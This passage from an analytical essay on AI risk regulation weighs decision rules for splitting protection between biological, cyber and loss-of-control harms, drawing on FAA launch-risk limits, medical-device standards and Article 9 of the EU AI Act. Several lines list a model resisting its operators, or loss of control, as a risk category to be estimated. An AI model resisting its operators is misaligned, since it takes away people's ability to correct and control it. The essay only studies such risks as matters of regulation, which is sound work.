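The worst-case rule leads to protection in both categories if high harm in one comes with low harm in the other. Suppose a single group of attackers will concentrate on either biology or computers, so that the biological and cyber harms are either 9 and 0.5 or 1 and 12. Giving 41% to biology and the rest to cyber protection leaves a harm of 5.5 in both cases, whereas giving everything to cyber protection could leave 9. Gilboa and Schmeidler's hedging axiom concerns this kind of mixture. The hedge relies on the factual claim that attackers will concentrate on one category, and a similar claim fails for accidents that can happen in both at once.

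A worst-case rule also divides the unit if the regulator cares about the largest harm in any one category instead of the total. The highest possible biological harm is then 9(1 − *x*) and the highest possible cyber harm is 12*x*. These are equal when biology gets 43%, and at that split neither harm can exceed about 5.1. The total could reach 10.3, compared with a maximum of 9 under the ordinary worst-case rule. To accept this higher possible total, the regulator has to believe that harms in different categories do not simply add up, perhaps because they fall on different people.

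Minimax regret divides the unit in the example without any such addition, as does satisficing with a target of 8. But the 44% that minimax regret gives to biology is not a floor, because it depends on the evidence about cyberattack. If new evidence showed that the cyber harm was at least 10, cyberattack would certainly be the larger danger and minimax regret would give biology nothing. Justifying a floor requires also assuming that the ranges will always overlap, or that the regulator should fix the shares now and keep them.

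The rule's recommendation can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone offers a specialised safeguard that cannot be combined with the others. It would leave no harm when *b* is 1 and *c* is 12, but 20 units when *b* is 9 and *c* is 0.5, and in every other state it is no better than the existing options. The regulator would reject it. Yet adding it to the options raises the largest regret about cyberattack from 11*x* to 1 + 11*x*, and the recommended share for biology falls from 44% to 38%. A developer who understood this could influence the result by proposing safeguards it had no intention of using.

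With satisficing, the allocation depends on whether the target applies to the total or to each category. If the harm in each category must be at most 6 in every case, biology has to get between a third and a half of the unit. If the total must also be at most 10, biology can get no more than a third, so only one-third meets both requirements. The floors come directly from the category targets. Testing more models would show whether a safeguard meets those targets, but not that each category should have its own target.

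Diminishing returns are also a reason to divide protection, as in the earlier spending example. If the first half of the unit removed three-quarters of the harm in either category, an equal division would leave at most 5.25 in total, and even the ordinary worst-case rule would recommend it over leaving 9. But this reason doesn't depend on uncertainty, since someone who knew the harms were exactly 5 and 6 would also divide the unit.

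### Whether rational choice requires exact probabilities

Many economists and philosophers reject the starting point of these rules. They argue that a rational person must have a probability for everything, even if it is a poor one. On this view, the regulator in the example should form a best estimate of *b* and *c* and put the whole unit against the larger.

Phillips-Robins presents one version of this view, the Dutch book argument. If a person's bets together violate the axioms of probability, someone else can take the other side and win for certain. The argument assumes that a rational person will always take one side of a bet. Many commentators find this far-fetched, since anyone can decline to gamble. Drawing on Milton Friedman's argument about people who must choose, Phillips-Robins replies that even doing nothing is a choice for a policymaker.

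That reply shows that a regulator has to act, but not that the regulator has an exact probability. Spending everything on cyber protection is as consistent with estimates of 6 for cyberattack and 5 for biological misuse as it is with estimates of 12 and 1. When people make several related choices, as with Ellsberg's urns, there may be no single set of probabilities that explains them all.

Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) gives a sharper argument. Its example uses two bets, one offered straight after the other, but two changes to a safety policy can have the same structure. The first change moves staff from biological to cyber protection, which adds 10 units of harm if attackers turn to biology and removes 15 if they do not. The second moves staff from cyber to biological protection, which removes 15 units if attackers turn to biology and adds 10 if they do not.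 Making both changes removes 5 units of harm whether or not attackers turn to biology.

The move towards cyber protection is worth making on its own if *p* is below 60%, and the move towards biological protection if *p* is above 40%. Anyone who assigns *p* an exact value will therefore accept at least one of them. A regulator who thinks *p* could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and who accepts a move only if it is worthwhile at every value in that range, will refuse both and miss the guaranteed gain from making both.

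One response is to judge whole plans instead of single steps. Making both changes is better than making neither under every probability distribution, so a regulator who knows that both are coming will not refuse both. Elga objects that this makes the right answer to the later offer depend on how the person answered the earlier one, even when nothing they care about has changed. The objection is weaker for a regulator, who can usually reopen the earlier decision and consider both changes together. The need to consider them together is a reason not to review each category in isolation, because the team responsible for biology would see only its own half of a worthwhile package.

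Exact probabilities make choices consistent, but they do not make them accurate. A regulator who estimates the harms at 5 and 4 and another who estimates them at 4 and 5 are both coherent, yet they will spend the whole unit on opposite categories. Exact probabilities do not lead to floors either, since in this example a regulator who uses them always spends everything on the category with the larger estimate. If coherence does require exact probabilities, the case for floors has to rest entirely on other reasons, such as those about attackers and fairness.

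### How much the worst case should count

A single extreme scenario can completely change what the worst-case rule recommends. In the example, cyber protection gets the whole unit because 12 is more than 9. If an expert describes a plausible biological attack with a harm of 13, the whole unit moves to biology. Under minimax regret, the same scenario has a smaller effect, raising biology's share from 44% to 53%. With either rule, whoever decides which scenarios are plausible has a lot of power over the result.

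Phillips-Robins uses the example of a new heart drug to show the danger of excessive caution. Trials suggest it will save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance of a serious, undetected long-term problem affecting millions of people. A rule based only on the worst possible outcome would require rejecting the drug, which is surely wrong.

Worst-case expected utility does not have to reject the drug, because it compares probability distributions rather than single outcomes. Suppose the drug would save 5,000 lives and the hidden problem would kill 2 million people. If the probability of the problem is at most 0.001%, the expected loss is at most 20 lives and the rule approves the drug. If the probability could be as high as 1%, the expected loss could be 20,000 lives and the rule rejects it. The verdict changes at 0.25%, so the regulator does not need to know the exact probability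 to approve the drug, but has to be confident that it is below that figure.

In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein examines the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He considers it a very poor general rule for regulation because it would often give up more than it protects. But he thinks it may make sense when the worst outcomes are extremely bad and regulators cannot assign probabilities to them. Even then, the choice is hard if removing the danger is very expensive or gives up a chance of very large benefits. Carpenter and colleagues cite a later paper in which he argues that regulators have to treat this kind of uncertainty as permanent.

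Tokson, who supports the worst-case approach for AI, limits it to technologies with a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. Phillips-Robins objects that any such limit reintroduces numerical probabilities. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable while a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not, so the cut-off has to depend on the harm. He argues that a regulator who has these numbers might as well use them in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. His objection goes too far, because a cut-off, like the filter requirement discussed earlier, needs only a rough estimate.

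Inaction can also have a dangerous worst case. Research on new pathogens, for example, might stop the next pandemic or start it. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, similarly argues that a decision on whether to release an AI system has to consider the worst case of withholding it, including its lost benefits, as well as the worst case of releasing it. If both could end in catastrophe, a rule based only on the worst outcome provides no way to choose between them, even if one catastrophe is much more likely.

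If a regulator uses expected values instead of the worst-case rule, one remote scenario may still determine the answer. Phillips-Robins describes the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", which holds that, under certain assumptions, a risk has an infinite expected loss if its extreme outcomes are not rare enough to ignore. This implies that society should spend nearly everything it has to prevent such a risk.

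Ellsberg's own rule takes a weighted average of the result under the best estimate and the result under the worst distribution. The more the regulator trusts the best estimate, the more weight it gets. Suppose the best estimates are 6 for biological misuse and 4 for cyberattack, with the same ranges as before. The whole unit then goes to protection against biological misuse if the best estimate has a weight above 60%, and to protection against cyberattack if the weight is below 60%. The rule makes the regulator's confidence explicit, but somebody has to choose the weight, and the rule does not produce a floor.

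### Which situation counts as the status quo

Unanimity with inertia keeps the current arrangement unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution being considered. If current rules divide protection equally, no other division meets that test, so the equal division stays. Rules that ignore biological misuse would stay too. Unanimity with inertia therefore gives a regulator a floor only if the current rules already include one.

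Under inertia, the decision whether to release an AI model may depend entirely on the starting point. Suppose that releasing a model would do between 0 and 20 units of harm, and that withholding it would do between 2 and 6, because people would lack the defences it could provide. Neither option is better under every distribution, so inertia would keep the model off the market before release but, on the same estimates, keep it on the market a year after release. The worst-case rule and minimax regret would both recommend withholding it at either time, because neither depends on the starting point.

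Bewley acknowledges that the status quo is hard to define for someone planning a lifetime of decisions, so he offers three versions of inertia. In the one he considers most realistic, people make approximate plans and abandon them only when they judge this necessary for an improvement. An investor with this attitude would turn down a new project unless it looked profitable under each of a large set of probabilities. A cautious rule for AI could treat a new model the same way, with non-release as the status quo. The caution then comes from putting the burden of proof on the developer, which is a judgement about responsibility and not a result of decision theory.

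One clear advantage of inertia is that it prevents people from losing money through circular swaps. Without it, a person who chose arbitrarily between options they could not compare might swap A for B, B for C, and C for A, paying a small fee each time, and end up with A again and less money. Bewley's rule allows a swap only if it is an improvement under every distribution, and a series of such improvements cannot lead back to a worse version of the starting point. A regulator who kept reallocating protection as one expert panel followed another could waste money in the same way.

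### When nobody can list the outcomes

All four rules assume that somebody can list the possible outcomes. The worst-case rule requires identifying the worst outcome, the regret rule requires listing the states in which the regulator might regret its choice, and satisficing requires models to run. Unanimity requires a set of distributions, each of which assigns probabilities to specified events. Nobody can list the unimagined AI harms that Carpenter and colleagues describe. They say that even for familiar categories, such as biological attacks and disruption of energy systems, nobody knows how the losses would be distributed. AEI similarly concludes that, under existing risk management, developers of AI applications can at best document and manage harms that they already know about or can anticipate.

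Carpenter and colleagues propose to lengthen the list through what they call dark speculation. An agency writes a detailed story about a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely it is and what it would cost, the agency publishes the story with a revised estimate of the risk, and the process starts again with a new story. They base this on a US government exercise that asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the hour, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. They want the writers to work independently of the underwriters and recommend working on several categories of risk in parallel.

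A detailed scenario can make people less afraid as well as more. A vague fear that AI will help terrorists has no obvious upper limit, but underwriters can ask how likely each step in a detailed scenario is. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain both excessive pessimism about implausible events and complacency about events that have not happened yet. Their case is a mathematical model that depends on assumptions about how well people imagine and estimate catastrophes, so it is still unclear how well underwriters would do with AI scenarios.

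The number of stories written about each category would also affect how the decision rules divide protection. If one team wrote fifty stories about biological attacks and another wrote five about cyberattacks, the worst biological story would probably be more extreme than the worst cyber story, simply because there were more biological stories. Under the worst-case rule, the whole unit of protection could then go to biology, even if the two dangers were equal. A regulator who used such stories would need to put similar effort into each category and use the underwriters' estimates as well as the stories to decide which extremes to admit.

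## How fine a comparison of risks the estimates can support

A developer who raises one risk to lower another makes people safer only if the reduction is larger than the increase. The developer and the regulator have only estimates of these changes, and the estimates must differ by some margin before anyone can be confident which change is actually larger.

### A test for two estimates

Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of *k* in either direction. More exactly, there is a 95% chance that the true risk lies between the estimate divided by *k* and the estimate multiplied by *k*. Assume also that the errors are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The error in the ratio of the two estimates then has a logarithm whose spread is √2 times as wide as for either estimate alone. To be confident at the 95% level that the risks differ, an assessor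 needs estimates that differ by a factor of more than

*k*^√2.

| Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of | The estimates must differ by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 100 | 670 |

Even very uncertain estimates can distinguish risks that differ greatly. A risk of 1 in 100 a year is distinguishable from a risk of 1 in 100,000 even if both estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100. Smaller differences require more accurate estimates. To tell the category figures of System A (0.9) from those of System C (1.4), an assessor would need estimates accurate to within a factor of about 1.37. System B's biological risk was 25 times its cyber risk, but even that gap is slightly too small to distinguish the two if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10.

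If one estimate is better than the other, the required ratio is

exp(√((ln *k*₁)² + (ln *k*₂)²)).

If a cyber risk is known to within a factor of 2 and a risk of loss of control to within a factor of 10, the estimates must differ by at least a factor of 11 to show which risk is larger. Knowing the cyber risk exactly would only reduce this to 10.

Comparing one estimate with a fixed limit is easier than comparing two estimates, because the limit has no error. If the maximum is 1 and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10, a regulator can be confident that a system complies when the estimate is below 0.1. A minimum safeguard stated as a maximum residual risk therefore requires less precise estimates than a trade between categories does, although they must still be quite precise.

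The 95% standard is a choice. If both estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 and one is twice the other, there is about a 66% chance that the larger estimate belongs to the larger risk. Someone who wants only to minimise the expected number of severe events would act on that 66% chance. The 95% standard matters to a regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer, or who doubts that the errors follow any known probability distribution.

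### One poorly known category can swamp the total

Suppose a system's cyber risk is 0.2, known to within a factor of 2, and its risk of loss of control is 1.0, known to within a factor of 10. The cyber risk then lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and the loss-of-control risk between 0.1 and 10, so the total could be anywhere from 0.2 to 10.4. If further study showed that the cyber risk was exactly 0.2, the total could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 10.2.

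The central estimates add up to 1.2, well within a limit of 3, but this sum understates the expected total. A limit on expected events applies to averages, and the average of a very uncertain risk is higher than its central estimate because the risk can exceed that estimate by much more than it can fall below it. With lognormal errors, a risk with a central estimate of 1.0, known to within a factor of 10, has an average of about 2.0. The expected total is therefore about 2.2, nearly twice the sum the developer would report.

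A developer who offsets a well-known risk with a poorly known one makes the same mistake. At a minimum, the regulator should ask for averages instead of central estimates. In this example, that doubles the weight given to loss of control and hardly changes the weight given to cyberattack.

### Bands and risk matrices

Assessors can also avoid claiming precision they do not have by estimating risks in broad bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. That method traces the chains of events that lead to an accident and estimates how likely each chain is. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. In the AI version, assessors therefore place likelihood and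 severity in bands, for example one for each order of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the results into a report card that includes an estimate of the total risk.

Bands of this width suit estimates that could be wrong by a factor of 10, but they support only coarse comparisons. Two risks in neighbouring bands may be almost equal or nearly 100 times apart. A regulator who wants one risk to be at least 26 times another can be sure of this only if at least two whole bands lie between them.

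Combining bands for likelihood and severity causes further problems. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid that rates each risk by its likelihood band and its severity band. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, less than 10% in some cases. They can give the same rating to very different risks and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

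A risk grid can give the higher rating to the risk with the lower expected toll. In a hypothetical grid, one row covers probabilities from 1% to 10%, the next covers 10% to 100%, and one column covers 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. A 9% chance of 9,000 deaths and an 11% chance of 1,100 deaths fall in the same column, and the second gets the higher rating because its probability is in the higher row. But the expected toll is 810 deaths for the first and 121 for the second.

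Cox also showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent harms are mild and rare ones severe, which is how most people would describe the harms from AI. This is a reason to keep each estimate and its range on record after assigning it to a band. Otherwise, a developer whose estimate is just above a lower band could get a better rating for a trivial improvement.

### How US launch regulators used uncertainty

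When the FAA set limits on the risk from rocket launches, it had to decide how much precision its estimates could support. The limits apply to the expected number of casualties among the public, which the agency calculates from the probability that the rocket fails and the harm a failure would cause.

In 1999 the FAA adopted the US Air Force's debris limit of 30 casualties per million launches. It then proposed to apply the same limit to the combined risk from debris, toxic release and distant blast. Commenters objected that this was too strict. The FAA called assessing total risk "ideal" and considered a higher combined limit, but it had no historical data to justify a higher number. In 2006 it therefore gave each hazard its own limit of 30 per million.

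It also had two technical objections to adding the hazards together. First, the cautious assumption differed from one hazard to another. Without data on where people were, a cautious analyst would assume that everyone was indoors, exposed to flying glass, when estimating harm from a blast, but that at least some people were outdoors when estimating harm from a toxic release. Second, the hazards injured people in different ways, which made it hard to count the injuries in one unit.

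When the agency published a new proposal in the Federal Register (2014), it thought it could answer both objections. The calculations counted only injuries rated "serious" or worse on a standard medical scale, whichever hazard caused them. Operators could use realistic assumptions, and one hazard usually accounted for most of the risk. For a SpaceX launch in 2012, the estimated risk was 98 to 121 per million from debris, less than 10 from toxic release and practically zero from blast. The proposal also pointed out that separate limits would allow a rocket with a risk of 30 per million from each of the three hazards, 90 in total, but forbid one with a debris risk of 31 and no other risk.

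The FAA set the combined limit of 100 per million in *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016). It deliberately stated the limit to one significant figure, as 1 in 10,000, so operators round their total before comparing it. A total of 149 per million passes, while 151 rounds up to 2 in 10,000 and fails. In practice, the permitted total rose from 90 per million to almost 150. The FAA expected the change to make 38 waivers unnecessary over ten years, saving industry and government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million.

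Its main evidence for rounding was that nobody knows how likely a rocket is to fail. The Delta II had failed 9 times in 227 launches before it carried NASA's GRAIL mission, yet valid methods put its probability of failure anywhere from less than 2% to more than 4%. For the third Falcon 9 mission, two methods that the FAA considered equally valid differed by about 40% for part of the flight. The problem is worse for new rockets. After two successful flights and no failures, the standard method gives a failure probability of 28%, with about a 20% chance that the true figure is at least twice as high. (A rocket that failed 56% of the time would still succeed twice in a row in 19% of cases.)

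ACTA, a company that had built a tool for calculating the uncertainty in launch-risk estimates, supported adding the hazards together but objected to the rounding. It called the difference between 100 and 149 per million "real and significant" and said the rule raised the limit to 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the errors were too large for a second digit to be meaningful.

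The FAA was right about any single launch. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2, two estimates would have to differ by a factor of 2.7 before anyone could confidently say which launch was riskier, and 149 is only 1.49 times 100. But ACTA was right about the limit as a policy. Over 1,000 launches, an average estimate of 149 expected casualties per million launches means about 0.15 expected casualties, and an average of 100 means 0.10. If all the estimates were too high or too low by the same factor, the launches averaging 149 would still carry 49% more risk.

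Rounding does not remove the sharp cut-off either. Nobody can tell a risk of 149 in a million from one of 151 any better than 100 from 101, so the rule moved the arbitrary line from 100 to 150. Any limit needs a line somewhere, and a regulator with uncertain estimates could as easily have moved it down, roughly as ACTA suggested with a limit of 9 in 100,000. The FAA rejected this as claiming too much precision. That is a fair objection to the wording, since a limit of 9 in 100,000 distinguishes 9 from 10, but it is not an objection to a stricter limit.

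ACTA also proposed a tiered approach, already in a standard for US test ranges, that requires more analysis and protection when the risk rises above 30 per million, and more still above 100 per million. The FAA saw potential value in this but considered it too large a change for the rule. A tiered approach would suit AI well, since a small error in an estimate would change the requirements somewhat instead of reversing a decision to release.

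The FAA based the new limit on the Air Force and NASA having both adopted 100 per million, and on a law that allows it to regulate launches only as far as necessary. It did not claim that a good safety record proved the limit safe, which was wise because the record is weak evidence. Even 5,000 launches, each with a total risk of 90 per million, would be expected to cause only 0.45 casualties, so a record without casualties would be unsurprising even if the true risk were twice the estimate.

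The limits on risk to any one person stayed separate for each hazard. For rockets that fly only once, each of the three hazards could expose an individual to a casualty risk of one in a million per launch, or three in a million in total. ACTA pointed out that reusable vehicles had a single limit of one in a million for the whole mission. The FAA said it had too little data to change the individual limits. It had also never needed to waive them, because operators can almost always find a reasonable way to protect a particular person. *Streamlined Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020) has since revised the launch rules, and the current text, in the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, applies the individual limit of one in a million to the three hazards combined.

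The FAA kept the hazards apart when it lacked data for a higher combined limit, but when it had a common unit and a precedent, it used the remaining uncertainty to justify a coarser limit on the total. Uncertainty therefore did not consistently lead it to set separate floors. An AI regulator who cites uncertainty as a reason for category floors has to explain why the same uncertainty would not justify a rough limit on total risk.

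### Errors that categories share

One explanation is that launch hazards share their largest source of error. The same rocket failure produces debris, toxic gas and blast, and the Federal Register proposal describes the probability of failure as typically the greatest source of uncertainty from gaps in knowledge. If the true probability is twice the estimate, all three risks and their total are also twice their estimates, but the ratios between the three risks do not change.

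The ratio test depends only on the errors that the categories do not share. Suppose the estimates of debris and blast risk could both be wrong by a factor of 10 because of the rocket's failure rate, and each by a factor of 1.5 for reasons specific to that hazard. An analyst can tell which risk is larger if they differ by a factor of only 1.8 (1.5^√2). Offsetting debris against blast can therefore be sound even if nobody knows the total risk.

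Risk estimates for different categories of AI harm share some errors. If a model is more capable than its tests suggest, the risks of biological misuse and cyberattack may both be higher than estimated. But the number of people who want to release a pathogen has little to do with the number who want to extort money from hospitals, and neither affects whether a model would resist its operators. Errors in estimating these factors are separate, and they are probably the largest errors.

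Comparisons within a category are more reliable than comparisons between categories. An assessor who does not know how many people will attempt a biological attack can still estimate that a filter will stop half of them, because the number of attempts is the same with and without the filter. A regulator can therefore trust a developer's claim to have halved a risk more readily than its claim that the reduction makes up for an increase in another category.

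### How far experts differ about AI risks

In a 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if society also adopted safeguards, including screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The fivefold increase can be informative even to a reader who doubts that 0.3% is right within a factor of 10, because each specialist applied the same assumptions about attackers to every answer.

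Estimates across categories agree much less. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the institute's 2022 tournament, in which specialists in each danger and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, estimated how likely each danger was to cause human extinction by 2100. The estimates predate current AI systems, but the differences between the groups still show how fine a comparison such estimates can support.

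| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |

The specialists and the superforecasters both ranked AI above engineered pathogens, but the specialists put the risk from AI at 3 times the risk from pathogens, while the superforecasters put it at 38 times. A government that divided its money between the two dangers in proportion to the risks would spend 25% on pathogens using the specialists' figures and less than 3% using the superforecasters'. Months of discussion during the tournament did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

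The medians also don't show how much the members of each group disagree. An aggregate limit would require estimates of the extra risk from one model with its safeguards in place, which are in one respect harder to make than these forecasts for the whole world.

### Whether ignorance favours equal shares

If nobody can rank the categories reliably, equal shares may seem the natural choice. Some of the best evidence for this comes from research on investment. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared putting the same amount of money into every available asset with 14 models that use past returns to choose the amounts. Many of the models correct for estimation error. The paper judged each strategy on seven datasets, using returns that had played no part in choosing the portfolio.

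No model was consistently better than equal division on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, or the amount of trading. The models could find better portfolios in principle, but errors in their inputs outweighed the gain. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that for US stocks a model would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal division among 25 assets, and about twice as much for 50 assets.

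Equal shares can be beaten. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* notes that the performance of the corrected models depends on the amount of data, and then looks for ways to do better. AI regulators have only a handful of categories, so they have fewer quantities to estimate than an investor with 50 assets, but they also have far less data on each.

The same effect can occur with safeguards. In the earlier example, a developer has 4 units to spend on reducing a biological risk of 8 and a cyber risk of 4, and the cyber risk costs twice as much to halve as the biological one. Suppose the developer knows everything except the size of the cyber risk, and divides the money as would be best if its estimate of that risk were correct.

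| Estimate of the cyber risk (really 4) | Spending on biological safeguards | True total risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.97 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 3.78 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 7.0 |

Spending 2 units on each category leaves a total of 4.0 and requires no estimate. Dividing the spending according to the estimate does better only if the estimate is right to within a factor of about 2, and it does much worse if the estimate is ten times too high.

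Equal spending differs from equal floors, although the two happen to coincide here. In the variation where cyber protection was far more expensive, capping each risk at 2 left the total 47% above the best possible, whereas dividing the same money equally would have left it only 2% above. The investment results therefore support dividing effort evenly when knowledge is poor, but not requiring the same residual risk in every category, which can force a developer to spend most of its money where it achieves least.

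*The 1/N Investment Strategy Is Optimal Under High Model Ambiguity* (Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, 2012) gives a mathematical argument for equal shares. An investor has a best guess at how returns will behave and considers every probability distribution within some distance of it. The distance depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the guess into the alternative. The investor picks the portfolio with the best worst-case result across these distributions. For a broad class of risk measures, the best portfolio approaches equal shares as the allowed distance grows.

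A version with two harms shows why. The best estimates are 5 for biological misuse and 6 for cyberattack, and as before the regulator has one unit of protection, with a share *x* going to biology. Let the errors in the two estimates be such that their squares add up to at most *r*². The worst-case harm is then

5(1 − *x*) + 6*x* + *r*√((1 − *x*)² + *x*²).

The last term is smallest when *x* is one half, and it matters more as *r* grows. The best share for biology is zero if *r* is 1 or less, 31% if *r* is 2, 43% if *r* is 5 and 46% if *r* is 10.

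This result assumes that if the biological estimate is wrong by the full amount *r*, the cyber estimate is exactly right. If both could be wrong by *r* at once, the worst case would be 5 + *x* + *r*, and the regulator would give everything to cyber protection however large *r* was. This is why the worst-case rule did not divide the unit in the earlier example. A regulator could defend the milder assumption if the errors had separate causes, but a hidden capability that made a model more dangerous in every category would violate it.

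The theorem also assumes that the investor is equally ignorant about every asset. An investor who knew much less about one asset would put less money into it. A less understood harm would instead get more protection, because protection reduces exposure to a harm while investment increases exposure to an asset. If the possible error is three times as large for loss of control as for cyberattack, and both errors are large compared with the difference between the best estimates, the same calculation gives loss of control about 90% of the protection. The argument supports spreading protection and giving extra to the least understood harm, provided that safeguards against that harm work as well as the others, which for loss of control may be as uncertain as the risk itself.

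### When to measure before adding a rule

A new floor and a better estimate both take money and time, and a better estimate is useful only if it could change what somebody does. In the example of the swamped total, the range of 0.2 to 10.4 lies on both sides of a limit of 3, so the regulator cannot confidently permit or forbid the system. If a study narrowed the error in the risk of loss of control from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2, and the central estimate stayed at 1.0, the total would lie between 0.6 and 2.4, and the regulator could approve the system without any new safeguard. A study of the cyber risk alone would still leave the total's range on both sides of the limit.

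Waiting for accidents is not a practical way to get such precision. If counting is the only source of error, *n* events determine a rate to within a factor of roughly exp(1.96/√*n*). The Delta II's nine failures determine its failure rate to within a factor of about 1.9. The regulator would need about 40 severe events in each category to distinguish System A's category risks from System C's by experience.

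The alternative is to measure the frequent steps that come before a severe event, such as how often a filter fails or how often outsiders breach security. This narrows the risk estimate only if those steps are the poorly known ones. Suppose a risk is the product of a filter's failure rate, known to within a factor of 1.2, and the number of serious attackers, known to within a factor of 10. Measuring the failure rate perfectly would still leave the risk uncertain by a factor of 10. Laboratories can test filters much more easily than they can count attackers, so they may keep refining the failure rate even though it contributes least to the uncertainty.

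The FAA's guidance on launch analysis, *AC 450.115-1B*, requires operators to account for all known sources of uncertainty and to identify the dominant source of each type of public risk, by phase of flight, hazard and kind of failure. An AI regulator could similarly ask developers which step in each category's risk estimate adds the most uncertainty, and what evidence would reduce it.

The Federal Register proposal distinguishes gaps in knowledge, which research can reduce, from random variation, which it cannot. An analyst planning a launch months ahead knows only the usual weather for that time of year, but a forecast on the day removes much of the uncertainty. Staged release of an AI model could similarly replace guesses about how people will use it with observations, if the developer can still withdraw the model after a bad result.

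Better estimates may also be worth less than they cost. In the spending example, a developer who knew the cyber risk exactly could match the result of equal spending with 3.75 units of safeguards instead of 4, so knowing the risk is worth a quarter of a unit to someone who would otherwise divide the money equally. If a study of the risk costs more than that, or finishes only after the developer has replaced the model, the money is better spent on safeguards.

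## Laws and standards that test each risk and the total

Medical device makers have worked for years under a combined rule, which tests each risk and the total, and the European Union has written two such rules for AI. Most of these texts set no numerical limits, so someone has to judge whether the risks are acceptable together without comparing a sum with a limit.

### Medical devices

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Suppose a company makes an insulin pump that might deliver the wrong dose, cause an infection where the needle enters, or stop when its battery fails. The company estimates each risk, adds safeguards and compares the remaining risk with criteria it set in advance. It then has to evaluate the pump's overall remaining risk.

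Every device needs this second evaluation even if each risk is acceptable on its own, as the trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021) points out. A device with 40 hazards, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously injuring a patient in a given year, would on average cause one serious injury a year for every 2,500 patients.

The standard's previous edition had manufacturers evaluate the overall risk in two steps. According to BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, it was unclear which criteria applied, which individual risks to include, and whether benefits counted in the first step. Under the 2019 edition, manufacturers make a single evaluation, in which they weigh all residual risks together against the benefits of using the device. They must record their method and criteria in their risk management plan.

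The test for each risk is less strict than a category floor, because the manufacturer can compare a risk above its criterion with the device's benefits and may still accept it. Outsourced Pharma (2020) reports that guidance on the standard also allows different levels of acceptability for individual risks and for the total. A combined rule needs that flexibility, since individual limits as high as the total limit would exclude nothing that the total limit allows.

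Weighing risks against benefits makes sense for an insulin pump because the patient who bears the risks also gets the benefits. This weighing is harder to justify for an AI model that could help someone release a pathogen, since most of the victims might never have used the model.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a similar test for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control the safety of a product. Paragraph 5 of *Article 9* requires safeguards that make the residual risk acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall.

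The paragraph sets no numerical limit and no common unit for measuring risks. The article covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so a company selling a hiring system might have to consider both unfair rejection of older applicants and leaks of personal data. There is no accepted way to convert one of these harms into the other, so the company cannot judge the overall risk by adding them up.

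"Overall" also covers only some risks, because paragraph 3 limits the article to those that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes a serious risk from the total if the provider can do nothing about it. Paragraph 8 requires providers to test systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. A maximum error rate could therefore serve as a numerical limit for one hazard, but the article does not require a similar limit for the total.

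A provider whose system passes both tests may still have to reduce risks further, because paragraph 5 also requires it to reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable residual risk to proportionality and to the engineering principle of making risks as low as reasonably practicable. Those standards can conflict with the feasibility requirement, since few people would call it reasonable to spend €10 million on a technically feasible safeguard that prevents €1,000 of damage.

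Nobody has to comply with Article 9 yet. It was due to apply to the first high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices

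A system already on the market before the rules apply must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the designs don't change. The amendments also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's requirements do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028.

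### The EU Code of Practice

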